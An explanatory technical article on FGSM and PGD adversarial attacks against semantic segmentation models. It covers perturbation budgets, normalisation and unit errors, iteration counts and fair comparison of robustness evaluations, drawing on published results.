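# FGSM and PGD attacks on semantic segmentation and other dense prediction: perturbation budgets, iteration counts and fair comparison

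## Semantic segmentation, adversarial perturbations and the two attacks

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car or sky. It belongs to dense prediction, the group of vision tasks with one output per pixel, which also includes depth estimation and optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames). The deep neural networks now used for these tasks are, like other neural networks, vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make the model go wrong. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows a photograph in which shifting each colour value by at most 2 of 255 grey levels is enough to change the entire label map of an ordinarily trained network.

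Researchers measure resistance to such changes by attacking a set of test images and scoring the model's predictions on them. They usually start with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

### Model outputs and scores

A segmentation model takes an image in which each pixel has three colour values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. For each pixel, it returns one number, called a logit, for each of K classes, and the class with the highest logit becomes the pixel's label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For an image of 400 by 300 pixels and 21 classes, the model takes 360,000 colour values and returns 2.52 million logits, which reduce to 120,000 labels.

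Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. The intersection over union of a class is the number of its pixels labelled correctly, divided by the number of pixels that belong to the class or received its label. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of this ratio over classes. Suppose a test set has two images of 100 pixels each. The first shows 80 pixels of road, 15 of car and 5 of pedestrian. The model correctly labels all the road pixels, 12 car pixels and 1 pedestrian pixel, and labels the other seven as road. The second image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, all labelled correctly.

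| Class | Pixels in class | Correct | Other pixels given this label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 170 | 170 | 7 | 170/177 = 96.0% |
| Car | 15 | 12 | 0 | 12/15 = 80.0% |
| Pedestrian | 15 | 11 | 0 | 11/15 = 73.3% |

Pixel accuracy is 193/200, or 96.5%, and mIoU is 83.1%. If an attack turned the 11 remaining pedestrian pixels into road, pixel accuracy would drop only to 91.0%, but mIoU would drop to 56.8%, because the IoU of one of the three classes would fall to zero. The table follows the standard practice of pooling the counts from both images before dividing. Image-wise mIoU, which scores each image and then averages the scores, gives a different number.

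Three datasets supply most of the published results. PASCAL VOC 2012 has 20 object classes and a background class. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of enlarging its training set from 1,464 images to 10,582. Cityscapes has street scenes with 19 classes, and *SegPGD* lists 2,975 training and 500 validation images for it. ADE20K covers a wider range of scenes and is harder. On unattacked images, the robust models that Croce and colleagues trained with one architecture reach 75.9% mIoU on VOC and 31.7% on ADE20K.

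The architectures that recur in this literature are these:

- PSPNet pools image features at several scales before it labels pixels.
- DeepLabv3 uses convolutions with gaps between the sampled points, so that each output draws on a wider area.
- UPerNet merges features from several depths of the network.
- Segmenter is built on a transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches.

Each of these segmentation models is built on a backbone, a network usually trained first to classify whole images. PSPNet and DeepLabv3 are mostly used with ResNet-50, UPerNet with ConvNeXt, and Segmenter with ViT-S.

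### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the image, y its correct label map, f the model and N the number of pixels. The attack adds a perturbation δ, an array of the same shape as the image, and tries to solve:

maximise over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(x + δ)ᵢ, yᵢ)

subject to: |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j, and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here i indexes the pixels, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, although several newer attacks use other losses. The perturbation budget ε limits the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ or maximum norm), so an attack may change every value in the image by up to ε. The second constraint keeps the result a valid image.

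Solving this with gradients requires access to the model's internals, which makes the attack white-box. A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's gradients, but can, for instance, compute the perturbation on another model. Gu and colleagues do this by building perturbations on PSPNet and testing them on DeepLabv3.

The problem above is also untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss with a particular wrong output t in place of y, which changes the plus sign in the update formula to a minus. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes this change for FGSM. In segmentation, t can be a whole invented scene. The attack in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) made a network give substitute labels to entire regions of Cityscapes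 images. Robustness scores mostly come from untargeted white-box attacks, since they are meant to measure how much of the output an attacker can spoil.

### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image classifiers. The derivation replaces the loss near x with a straight-line approximation. If gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to colour value j, then

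L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

Each term depends on one δⱼ only, so the largest sum comes from moving every colour value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)) )

where clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Under the approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of all |gⱼ|. Each contribution is tiny, but an image has hundreds of thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as their explanation of adversarial examples in general: a model that behaves almost linearly in a space of very many dimensions will be vulnerable.

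FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. When such a classifier was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 (a large budget, though tolerable for images that are nearly pure black and white). For a deep network FGSM is only an approximation, because the gradient at x may describe the loss poorly at a distance of ε. Its advantage is speed, since it evaluates the model and its gradient only once, in a single forward-backward pass. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it was designed to be fast, not optimal.

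The obvious repair is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this under the name "basic iterative method", moving each value by one grey level at a time and clipping the result back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified the procedure as projected gradient descent and ran it from random starting points. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) In the form now common for segmentation, PGD is:

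x₀ = clip( x + u ), with each value of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) ) )

The step size α is how far one step moves each colour value. Π is the projection onto the budget. With the maximum norm, it sets any value outside the range from x − ε to x + ε to the nearer end of that range.

Take a single colour value of 0.50 and a budget of 8/255, about 0.0314. The allowed range runs from 0.4686 to 0.5314. Assume that the gradient for this value stays positive throughout. FGSM moves it to 0.5314 at once. PGD with α = 0.01, the step size that Gu and colleagues use at this budget, gets there in four steps if it starts from the clean image:

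| PGD step | After the gradient step | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5100 | 0.5100 |
| 2 | 0.5200 | 0.5200 |
| 3 | 0.5300 | 0.5300 |
| 4 | 0.5400 | 0.5314 |

If the random start is 0.48, the same four steps end at 0.52, still inside the budget. A value that starts at the bottom of the budget's range needs seven steps to reach the top. Clipping to valid colours matters only near 0 and 1. For example, a value of 0.99 can rise only to 1, although the budget alone would allow 1.0214.

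If the gradient sign stays constant, PGD started from the clean image produces the same image as FGSM but takes four times as much computation. The extra steps help only where the sign changes along the way. After two or three steps, the image has changed and the gradient for some colour values has reversed, so PGD can move those values in the other direction, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step.

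Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD finds close to the highest loss that a gradient-based attack can reach. On MNIST and CIFAR10, two small image-classification datasets, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. These experiments measured the loss of classifiers, which closely tracks the attacker's success. Loss tracks success less closely in segmentation because, as Gu and colleagues observe, the total loss can keep growing on pixels that are already wrong without any further pixel changing its label.

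In the same work, Mądry and colleagues gave the main defence its standard form. Adversarial training perturbs the training images by attacking the current model, then updates the weights so that the model labels the perturbed images correctly. Formally, it seeks the weights θ that minimise the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget. An attack such as PGD approximates this maximum.

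### One perturbation against every pixel

An attack on a segmentation model can perturb the same number of colour values as an attack on a classifier, with the same budget for each, but it must change 100,000 or more labels instead of one, according to Croce and colleagues.

Modern networks use a wide surrounding area to label each pixel, so a single colour value influences many labels and the pixels cannot be attacked one by one. The attack instead changes each colour value according to a gradient summed over pixels. For example, if only three pixels depend on a certain colour value, and their losses have gradients of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.9 with respect to it, the sum is −0.3 and the attack lowers the value. This raises the third pixel's loss but reduces the other two, so the step gains nothing if the third pixel was already misclassified.

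*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this problem. It treats a classifier as having one target, a segmentation model as having one per pixel, and an object detector as having one per candidate box (there can be far more boxes than pixels). Its algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), picks a wrong class for each pixel and repeatedly follows the summed gradient of only the pixels that are still classified correctly. DAG has no fixed ε and stops when all its targets are misclassified or after 200 iterations. On VOC images, it cut the mIoU of FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network, from 65.49% to 4.09%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of these perturbations, mIoU stayed at 65.47%, so the damage came almost entirely from the perturbations' spatial pattern rather than their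 size.

The DAG paper lists two studies of segmentation on Cityscapes as concurrent work: one by Fischer and colleagues, and one by Metzen and colleagues on universal perturbations, which fool a model on many images at once. DAG did not have a fixed maximum-norm budget. Croce and colleagues credit a 2018 study by Arnab, Miksik and Torr with the plain use of FGSM and PGD with cross-entropy on segmentation models.

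Xie and colleagues reported that DAG needed 54 iterations on average against FCN-VGG and that fewer than 1% of images failed to converge. However, *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony and colleagues, 2022) reports that on a dataset like Cityscapes, even hundreds of iterations rarely fool every pixel, and that the published DAG code stops once 99% of pixels are wrong. The difference may be partly due to that stopping rule and to Xie and colleagues' choice to leave background pixels out of the attack.

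According to Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) in *TsallisPGD*, early attacks on segmentation models used PGD unchanged from classification and converged slowly, which led to the mistaken belief that these models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

That mistake comes from treating a failed attack as a property of the model. For any model, image and budget, some perturbation leaves the lowest score. An attack returns one perturbation within the budget, but not necessarily the worst one, so the score after the attack is either equal to or higher than the true worst-case score. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) therefore describes its results, which come from ten attacks on every image, as upper bounds on robust performance.

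An attack can thus show that a model is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is robust. If an attack reduces a model's score to 0%, anyone can check the result by running the model on the perturbed images. If the score stays at 50%, either no worse perturbation exists within the budget or the attack missed it. The attack may have taken too few steps, started from a bad point, focused on pixels that were already wrong, or followed gradients that carry no useful information. Mądry and colleagues say that one can never be certain an attack has found the "most adversarial" example. Proving robustness would require an argument that covers every perturbation in the budget, which running more attacks does not provide.

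Measurements by Gu and colleagues show how far the bound can be from the true value. They attacked two adversarially trained PSPNet models on VOC at ε = 8/255. One was trained with DDC-AT, a segmentation-specific method by Xu and colleagues, and the other with ordinary adversarial training using three PGD steps. The number after "PGD" is the number of attack steps, and the entries are mIoU in per cent.

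| Model | Unattacked | PGD10 | PGD20 | PGD40 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 75.89 | 28.46 | 19.03 | 14.30 | 10.51 |
| Three-step PGD training | 74.51 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |

Only the attack changes between columns, yet the DDC-AT score falls by almost two thirds. DDC-AT also looks better than the other model under 10 or 20 steps but worse under 40 or 100. Each score is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and one bound may be looser than the other, so the scores can't establish which model is more robust. Stronger attacks have since left little robustness to compare. Halmosi and colleagues measured a robust mIoU on VOC of 0.00% for a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT and 0.06% for one trained with PGD on half clean, half attacked images.

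Other models hold up better. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet on VOC that kept 71.7% pixel accuracy at 8/255 under their attack ensemble, which runs several attacks on every image and keeps the most damaging result. Three years later, Matyasko and colleagues attacked the same type of model with a combination built on a different family of losses and measured 71.2%. The close agreement between differently designed attacks makes it more plausible that the true value is not far below. But it remains an upper bound, and mIoU agrees less closely in the two tests, at 34.6% and 36.3%.

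## Choosing the perturbation budget

In the test by Croce and colleagues, the UPerNet kept 88.6% pixel accuracy at a perturbation budget ε of 4/255, 71.7% at 8/255 and 28.1% at 12/255 under the same attacks. A robustness score therefore means little without its ε. The choice of ε also determines whether a test can distinguish between two models or two attacks.

### What 8/255, 4/255 and 0.03 mean

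An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales it to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 is therefore 8 grey levels, or about 3.1% of the full range.

A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 grey levels, about a third of a level below 8/255, but researchers often treat the two as equal. Halmosi and colleagues, for example, trained models at 0.03 and attacked them at 8/255. On the UPerNet above, accuracy falls by about 4 points per grey level between 4/255 and 8/255 and by about 11 between 8/255 and 12/255, so the difference in budget could change accuracy by very roughly 1.5 to 4 points.

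Perturbation budgets are based partly on what people can see and partly on habit. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested FGSM and iterative attacks at eight budgets from 0.25 to 32 grey levels, stopping at 32 because the perturbation is conspicuous there. It is less clear where perturbations become visible, even within their paper. They call perturbations of 4 grey levels imperceptible in one caption, but write in the text that visibility starts at 4. They describe changes at 8 as visible on careful inspection in one place and conspicuous in another.

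*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) cites that study for its budget of 0.03 × 255, on the grounds that people could notice anything larger. It uses a step size of 0.01 × 255, which Gu and colleagues kept. By 2024, Halmosi and colleagues described 8/255 as general practice. Croce and colleagues instead trained with 4/255 because they built their segmentation models on robust ImageNet classifiers, which use that budget.

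### Errors of unit

Xu and colleagues write their budget as 0.03 × 255 because it applies to colour values from 0 to 255. Using 0.03 alone on this scale allows a change of only 0.03 grey levels, 255 times smaller than intended, and almost any model will look robust. The opposite mistake, setting ε = 8 on images scaled from 0 to 1, removes the limit altogether, because no valid change can exceed 1.

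Colour normalisation causes a subtler error. Most networks expect each colour value v in the form

v′ = (v − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that colour channel over a large set of images. The usual ImageNet values of σ are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. An attack that runs on normalised images and moves v′ by ε moves the real colour value by only εσ, so a nominal 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8 grey levels. Keeping the true budget would require ε/σ in each channel, about 0.14 instead of 0.031. A factor of this size can change the verdict on a model completely: Croce and colleagues measured 4.9% pixel accuracy for a normally trained UPerNet at 1/255 and 70.0% at a quarter of that budget.

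Clipping can produce the opposite error. According to its *Attacks API* page, the open-source Segmentation Robustness Framework clips images attacked with FGSM or PGD to the range from 0 to 1. This is right for unnormalised images, but normalised red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2, given the usual red mean of 0.485. On the 0–255 scale, clipping them would turn every red value below 124 into 124 and every value above 182 into 182. The image would lose most of its contrast, and the model's score would fall for reasons unrelated to the attack.

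Making normalisation the model's first layer avoids both problems, because the attack then works on plain 0–1 images. A quick check is to subtract the original image from the attacked one and multiply the largest absolute difference by 255. The result should not exceed the budget in grey levels, and for FGSM the two should normally be equal.

Library defaults can also cause mismatched budgets. In the code of the Segmentation Robustness Framework, FGSM and PGD default to 2/255. Two related attacks default to 8/255: R+FGSM, which starts with a random sign step, and TPGD, which pushes the prediction away from the model's output on the clean image. The overview on the same page gives their default as 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, and its sample configuration sets all four attacks to 0.02, or 5.1 grey levels. A user who ran all four with the defaults in the code would give two of them a budget four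 times larger, and could easily attribute the resulting difference in damage to the algorithms.

### Budgets below one grey level

Arnab and colleagues point out that a perturbation of ε = 0.25 grey levels usually leaves an image's whole-number colour values unchanged, yet every model they tested lost at least 9% of its clean-image IoU at this budget. Croce and colleagues found a larger effect with stronger attacks. Their normally trained UPerNet lost 23.4 points of pixel accuracy at the same budget (0.25/255).

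Such an attack can't be delivered as an ordinary 8-bit image file, because saving rounds each value to the nearest whole number and removes any change of less than half a grey level. Rony and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own attack and add that none of the attacks they compared produces valid 8-bit images. Rounding also helps explain why JPEG compression can weaken very small perturbations, since Arnab and colleagues note that JPEG discards some fine detail and then rounds the result to whole numbers.

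Rounding matters for larger budgets too. At ε = 0.03, an attack can change a value by up to 7.65 grey levels. Rounding to the nearest integer turns this maximum change into 8, which exceeds the budget. Rounding towards the original image gives 7, which stays within the budget but weakens the attack. At ε = 8/255, the maximum change is exactly 8 grey levels, so rounding does not alter it.

Tests below one grey level are still useful because they show how a network responds to the real-valued inputs it computes with. For normally trained models, they also cover the only range in which the score is close to neither its clean value nor zero.

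### How accuracy falls as ε grows

Croce and colleagues ran their attack ensemble on each model at several budgets. Each table entry gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, both in per cent. A dash means they reported no result at that budget.

| ε | Normal UPerNet, VOC | Robust UPerNet, VOC | Two-step UPerNet, ADE20K | Robust UPerNet, ADE20K | Robust Segmenter, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 93.4 / 77.2 | 92.7 / 75.9 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
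| 0.25/255 | 70.0 / 36.9 | – | 58.5 / 20.9 | – | – |
| 0.5/255 | 31.1 / 8.6 | – | 27.5 / 5.1 | – | – |
| 1/255 | 4.9 / 0.6 | – | 0.8 / 0.0 | – | – |
| 4/255 | – | 88.6 / 64.9 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | – | 71.7 / 34.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.4 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 5.4 |
| 12/255 | – | 28.1 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

The two VOC models score almost the same on clean images, but their informative ranges of ε are very different. By linear interpolation between the measured points, accuracy falls below 50% at about 0.4/255 for the normal model and about 10/255 for the robust one, a budget some 25 times larger. At 8/255 the normal model's accuracy is too low to show any further loss, while at 0.5/255 the robust model should lose very little, since it loses only 4.1 points at 4/255.

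The two-step UPerNet should be grouped with the normal model, although Croce and colleagues trained it adversarially at 4/255. They used only two attack steps and started from an ordinary backbone, and the model has almost no accuracy left at 1/255. Testing only at 4/255 or above would not show that it retains some resistance at smaller budgets.

Comparisons between robust models can also change with ε. On ADE20K the robust UPerNet and Segmenter are 0.2 points apart in accuracy at 4/255, but Segmenter leads by 6.9 points at 8/255. In mIoU, UPerNet leads at 4/255 and Segmenter at the two larger budgets.

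Three other UPerNet models from the same study, all trained on VOC at 4/255, show even larger differences in accuracy. They vary in the backbone they started from, the number of attack steps in training and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The entries are pixel accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone at the start | Training steps | Epochs | Unattacked | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
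| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |

The three models look interchangeable at 4/255, but at 8/255 the one trained with five steps is 15 and 21 points ahead of the other two, even though it has the lowest accuracy on clean images. In another comparison, a UPerNet trained for 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone matches the robust UPerNet from the opening of this section at 4/255 (both 88.6%) and almost matches it at 8/255 (71.5% against 71.7%), but is 4.4 points behind at 12/255.

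Older results also show that model rankings can depend on the perturbation budget. On Cityscapes, Arnab and colleagues found Dilated-Net more robust than two lightweight networks, E-Net and ICNet, only under single-step attacks with budgets of 4 grey levels or more.

Testing at large ε also checks the attack itself. A larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the true worst-case score can never rise as ε grows, and a rise in the measured score is a sign that the attack is failing. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, leaving the model no information about the original. Croce and colleagues found that larger budgets eventually drove the accuracy of their models to zero, and took this as evidence that the gradients were informative. A score that levels off well above zero would suggest gradient masking, in which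 damaging perturbations exist but following the gradients does not find them.

### How the gap between attacks depends on ε

A weak attack and a strong one can give nearly the same score at one budget and very different scores at another. Croce and colleagues compared their ensemble of attacks with SegPGD and CosPGD, two versions of PGD whose losses put less weight on pixels that are already misclassified. The last two columns show how many points higher pixel accuracy is under each of these two attacks than under the ensemble.

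| VOC model | ε | Accuracy under the ensemble (%) | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal UPerNet | 0.25/255 | 70.0 | +4.0 | +6.6 |
| Normal UPerNet | 0.5/255 | 31.1 | +11.9 | +15.8 |
| Normal UPerNet | 1/255 | 4.9 | +8.0 | +12.3 |
| Robust UPerNet | 4/255 | 88.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Robust UPerNet | 8/255 | 71.7 | +2.5 | +6.1 |
| Robust UPerNet | 12/255 | 28.1 | +17.2 | +28.5 |

On the normal model, the gaps between attacks grow and then shrink. This is expected because all attacks give the same result at ε = 0, where they cannot change the image, and again once they have all reduced accuracy to zero. At 12/255 they have not all done so on the robust model, so its gaps are still growing. CosPGD leaves its mIoU 0.7, 12.7 and 20.9 points higher than the ensemble does at the three budgets.

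How CosPGD compares with the ensemble on the robust model depends on the budget. At 4/255 CosPGD appears as strong as the ensemble and takes much less compute, but at 12/255 using it instead of the ensemble would double the reported accuracy, from 28.1% to 56.6%. The ranking of single attacks can also change with the budget. Two attacks in the ensemble differ only in their loss. At 4/255 the first leaves the robust model with 88.7% accuracy and the second with 89.2%, but at 12/255 the first leaves it with 38.6% and the second with 31.5%.

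Part of the largest gap, 28.5 points at 12/255, may come from how the comparison was set up. Croce and colleagues had to write their own versions of SegPGD and CosPGD, as they explain in their appendix. They tuned the step sizes only at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other budgets, which gave a step size of 0.006 at 12/255. A better step size there might have narrowed the gap. The ensemble also benefits from three separate runs and a different optimiser. But the gap to CosPGD already grows from 0.4 points at 4/255 to 6.1 points at 8/255, where the step sizes were tuned, so extrapolation cannot explain the whole pattern.

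### Testing away from the training radius

Croce and colleagues trained all their robust models at 4/255 and tested them at up to 12/255. Training at a given radius does not guarantee robustness at that radius, as the two-step UPerNet on ADE20K shows. Models can also stay robust beyond their training radius. The best VOC models lose only about 4 points at 4/255 and still label most pixels correctly at 8/255.

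Testing beyond the training radius can also reveal what a change in training achieved. When Croce and colleagues raised the number of attack steps used in training from two to five for the UPerNet with a robust backbone, accuracy at the training radius of 4/255 rose by only 1.9 points, from 86.7% to 88.6%, while accuracy at 8/255 rose by 21.5 points, from 50.2% to 71.7%. Testing only at 4/255 would have made the extra computation seem hardly worthwhile.

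Robustness tests are harder to interpret when the models were trained at different radii. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet at 8/255 and reported 17.0% mIoU at that budget after 100 steps of SegPGD. The PSPNet of Croce and colleagues, trained at 4/255, scores 11.2% at 8/255 under an ensemble of attacks. The second model faced both a budget larger than its training radius and a stronger attack, so these scores don't show which model is more robust. A fairer comparison would run the same attack on both models at 4/255 and 8/255 and report each model's training radius beside its scores.

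### Euclidean budgets

Some attacks limit the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm of the perturbation instead of its largest entry:

‖δ‖₂ = √( Σⱼ δⱼ² ) ≤ ε

The best single step under the straight-line approximation then follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, and not its sign:

x′ = clip( x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Under an L2 budget, PGD changes input values with large gradients more than the rest. If ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

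An ℓ2 budget limits a total, so its meaning depends on the number of values in the image. If every value changes by c, the norm is c times the square root of that number. For c = 8/255:

| Image size | Colour values | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 512 × 512 | 786,432 | 27.8 |
| 1024 × 512 | 1,572,864 | 39.3 |
| 2048 × 1024 | 6,291,456 | 78.7 |

Doubling both sides of an image doubles the ℓ2 norm of the same visible change. An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 allows an even change of 8 grey levels at 224 × 224, but only 3.5 at 512 × 512 and 1.2 at 2048 × 1024. Image size can vary even between studies of the same dataset. In their attacks on Cityscapes, Arnab and colleagues shrank the images to 1024 × 512, while Rony and colleagues kept the full 2048 × 1024 for most of their models. Two such studies with the same ℓ2 budget may therefore allow quite different changes per pixel. The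 maximum norm avoids this problem because a limit of 8 grey levels per value is the same at any image size.

An attacker can also concentrate an ℓ2 budget in one place. A norm of 12.2 is enough to turn a 7 by 7 pixel block from black to white while leaving the rest of the image untouched. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 does not allow this change.

Xu and colleagues used the same figure, 0.03 × 255 (7.65), for both kinds of budget. Their three-step ℓ2 attack cut the mIoU of an undefended PSPNet on VOC from 76.9% to 15.7%. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an ℓ2 norm of 7.65 spread evenly over a 512 × 512 image changes each value by less than 0.01 grey levels, which looks far too small to do so much damage. If they run from 0 to 1, the change is about 2.2 grey levels, which is plausible. Readers cannot compare this result with another ℓ2 attack without knowing the scale and the image size.

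### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing ε and looking for the most damage, it fixes the damage and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖∞

subject to: the label of f(x + δ)ᵢ differs from yᵢ for every pixel i, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any colour value. A full-size Cityscapes image has about 2 million pixels and so about 2 million constraints. Rony and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. On a full-size Cityscapes image with every pixel labelled, it would leave about 21,000 pixels that may stay correct.

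The result for each image is then the size of the smallest successful perturbation found. Plotting the share of images for which this size exceeds ε, for every ε, gives a complete robustness curve without choosing a budget in advance. Like a robustness score at fixed ε, the curve is an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations.

DAG, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, fits this framework only loosely, because it makes no attempt to shrink the perturbation it finds. PDPGD, a classification attack that Rony and colleagues adapted, gives each pixel a weight and adjusts the weights and the perturbation together. Their own attack, ALMA prox, minimises

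‖δ‖∞ + Σᵢ mᵢ P(dᵢ, ρᵢ, μᵢ)

dᵢ compares the logit of the correct class with the highest other logit and becomes negative once pixel i is wrong. P is a penalty that grows with dᵢ, and ρᵢ and μᵢ set its strength for each pixel. The mask mᵢ, which is 0 or 1, removes unlabelled pixels from the sum. It also removes a gradually growing share of the pixels that are hardest to misclassify, up to the 1% that may stay correct.

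Each iteration of ALMA prox first takes a gradient step on the penalties, which changes the image to make the model misclassify more pixels. A proximal step then reduces the maximum norm of the perturbation by cutting its largest entries, which alone determine that norm, down to a common level. For example, a proximal step of strength 0.5 would turn a perturbation with entries 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 into one with entries 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, because the cuts of 0.4 and 0.1 add up to 0.5. Running 500 iterations on all 500 Cityscapes validation images took about 24 hours with the largest model.

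For comparison, Rony and colleagues turned ordinary PGD into a minimum-norm attack by running 40 steps at each of 13 budgets chosen by binary search. The table gives the median, then the mean, size of the untargeted perturbations in grey levels. A failed attack counts as 255.

| Model and dataset | PGD, cross-entropy | DAG, larger step size | PDPGD | ALMA prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, VOC | 80.10 / 120.93 | 5.69 / 6.63 | 0.73 / 1.77 | 0.32 / 0.34 |
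| HRNet, VOC | 152.08 / 136.05 | 8.80 / 10.61 | 1.52 / 2.43 | 0.51 / 0.56 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 255.00 / 236.77 | 6.30 / 7.51 | 1.06 / 2.82 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 255.00 / 188.15 | 8.83 / 9.02 | 1.39 / 3.05 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

These models are trained normally, and ALMA prox needs a perturbation of about half a grey level or less for a typical image. PGD fails on more than half of the Cityscapes images at any budget, partly because the criterion is so strict that an attack still fails if it makes the model misclassify 98% of the pixels. The rule for failures also makes the mean and the median differ. FMN, another adapted classification attack, has a median of 1.97 on the Cityscapes DeepLabV3+ but a mean of 96.57, because it fails on about 35% of the images.

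Perturbations of at most 0.55/255 reduced that DeepLabV3+ to 2.1% mIoU. Rony and colleagues say this contradicts Arnab and colleagues, whose models kept about 50% at 1/255. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so their results don't conflict directly. Still, Croce and colleagues' normally trained UPerNet kept only 0.6% mIoU at 1/255 on VOC, which supports the view that the earlier attacks were too weak.

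### Minimum-norm attacks on robust models

Researchers disagree on whether ALMA prox is equally strong against robust models. Rony and colleagues tested it on a DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT and found median perturbations of 0.78 grey levels on VOC and 0.81 on Cityscapes, far below the 12.05 and 16.99 that DAG needed. But DDC-AT models have since turned out to have almost no robustness, so this was a poor test of the attack's strength against robust models.

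Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison on 160 VOC images with their own models, using the 99% criterion. On the normal UPerNet, ALMA prox did about as well as their ensemble and as one of the ensemble's attacks run alone. On the robust UPerNet, that single attack, with 300 iterations, met the criterion on every image at 32/255. ALMA prox, with 500 iterations and its default settings, failed on 77% of the images at that budget, so its curve alone would have made the model look far more robust than it is.

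Croce and colleagues showed that the attack is unreliable on robust models at its default settings. Those settings may be part of the reason, because they come from experiments in which changes of less than one grey level were enough to fool most models, while the robust UPerNet requires changes many times larger. Croce and colleagues did not report a run with settings adjusted for larger perturbations, so it is unclear how well a tuned version would work.

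Halmosi and colleagues used these attacks at a fixed budget of 8/255. They ran ALMA prox, PDPGD and two versions of DAG on every image, shrank any perturbation that exceeded the budget until it fitted, and added the results to those of six fixed-budget attacks. Shrinking a perturbation can make it much less effective, since the attack optimised it at its original size. Even so, none of the ten attacks dominated all the others, and different models were often vulnerable to different attacks.

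## One step or many: iteration count and step size

Besides a budget, a PGD attack needs a number of steps T and a step size α. Arnab and colleagues made the number of steps depend on the budget. Their result tables cover nine networks on VOC and six on Cityscapes, none of them trained to resist attacks. They tested each network at eight budgets with FGSM, an iterative FGSM, and a targeted version of each, which pushes every pixel's prediction towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The untargeted iterative attack is PGD started from the clean image instead of a random point.

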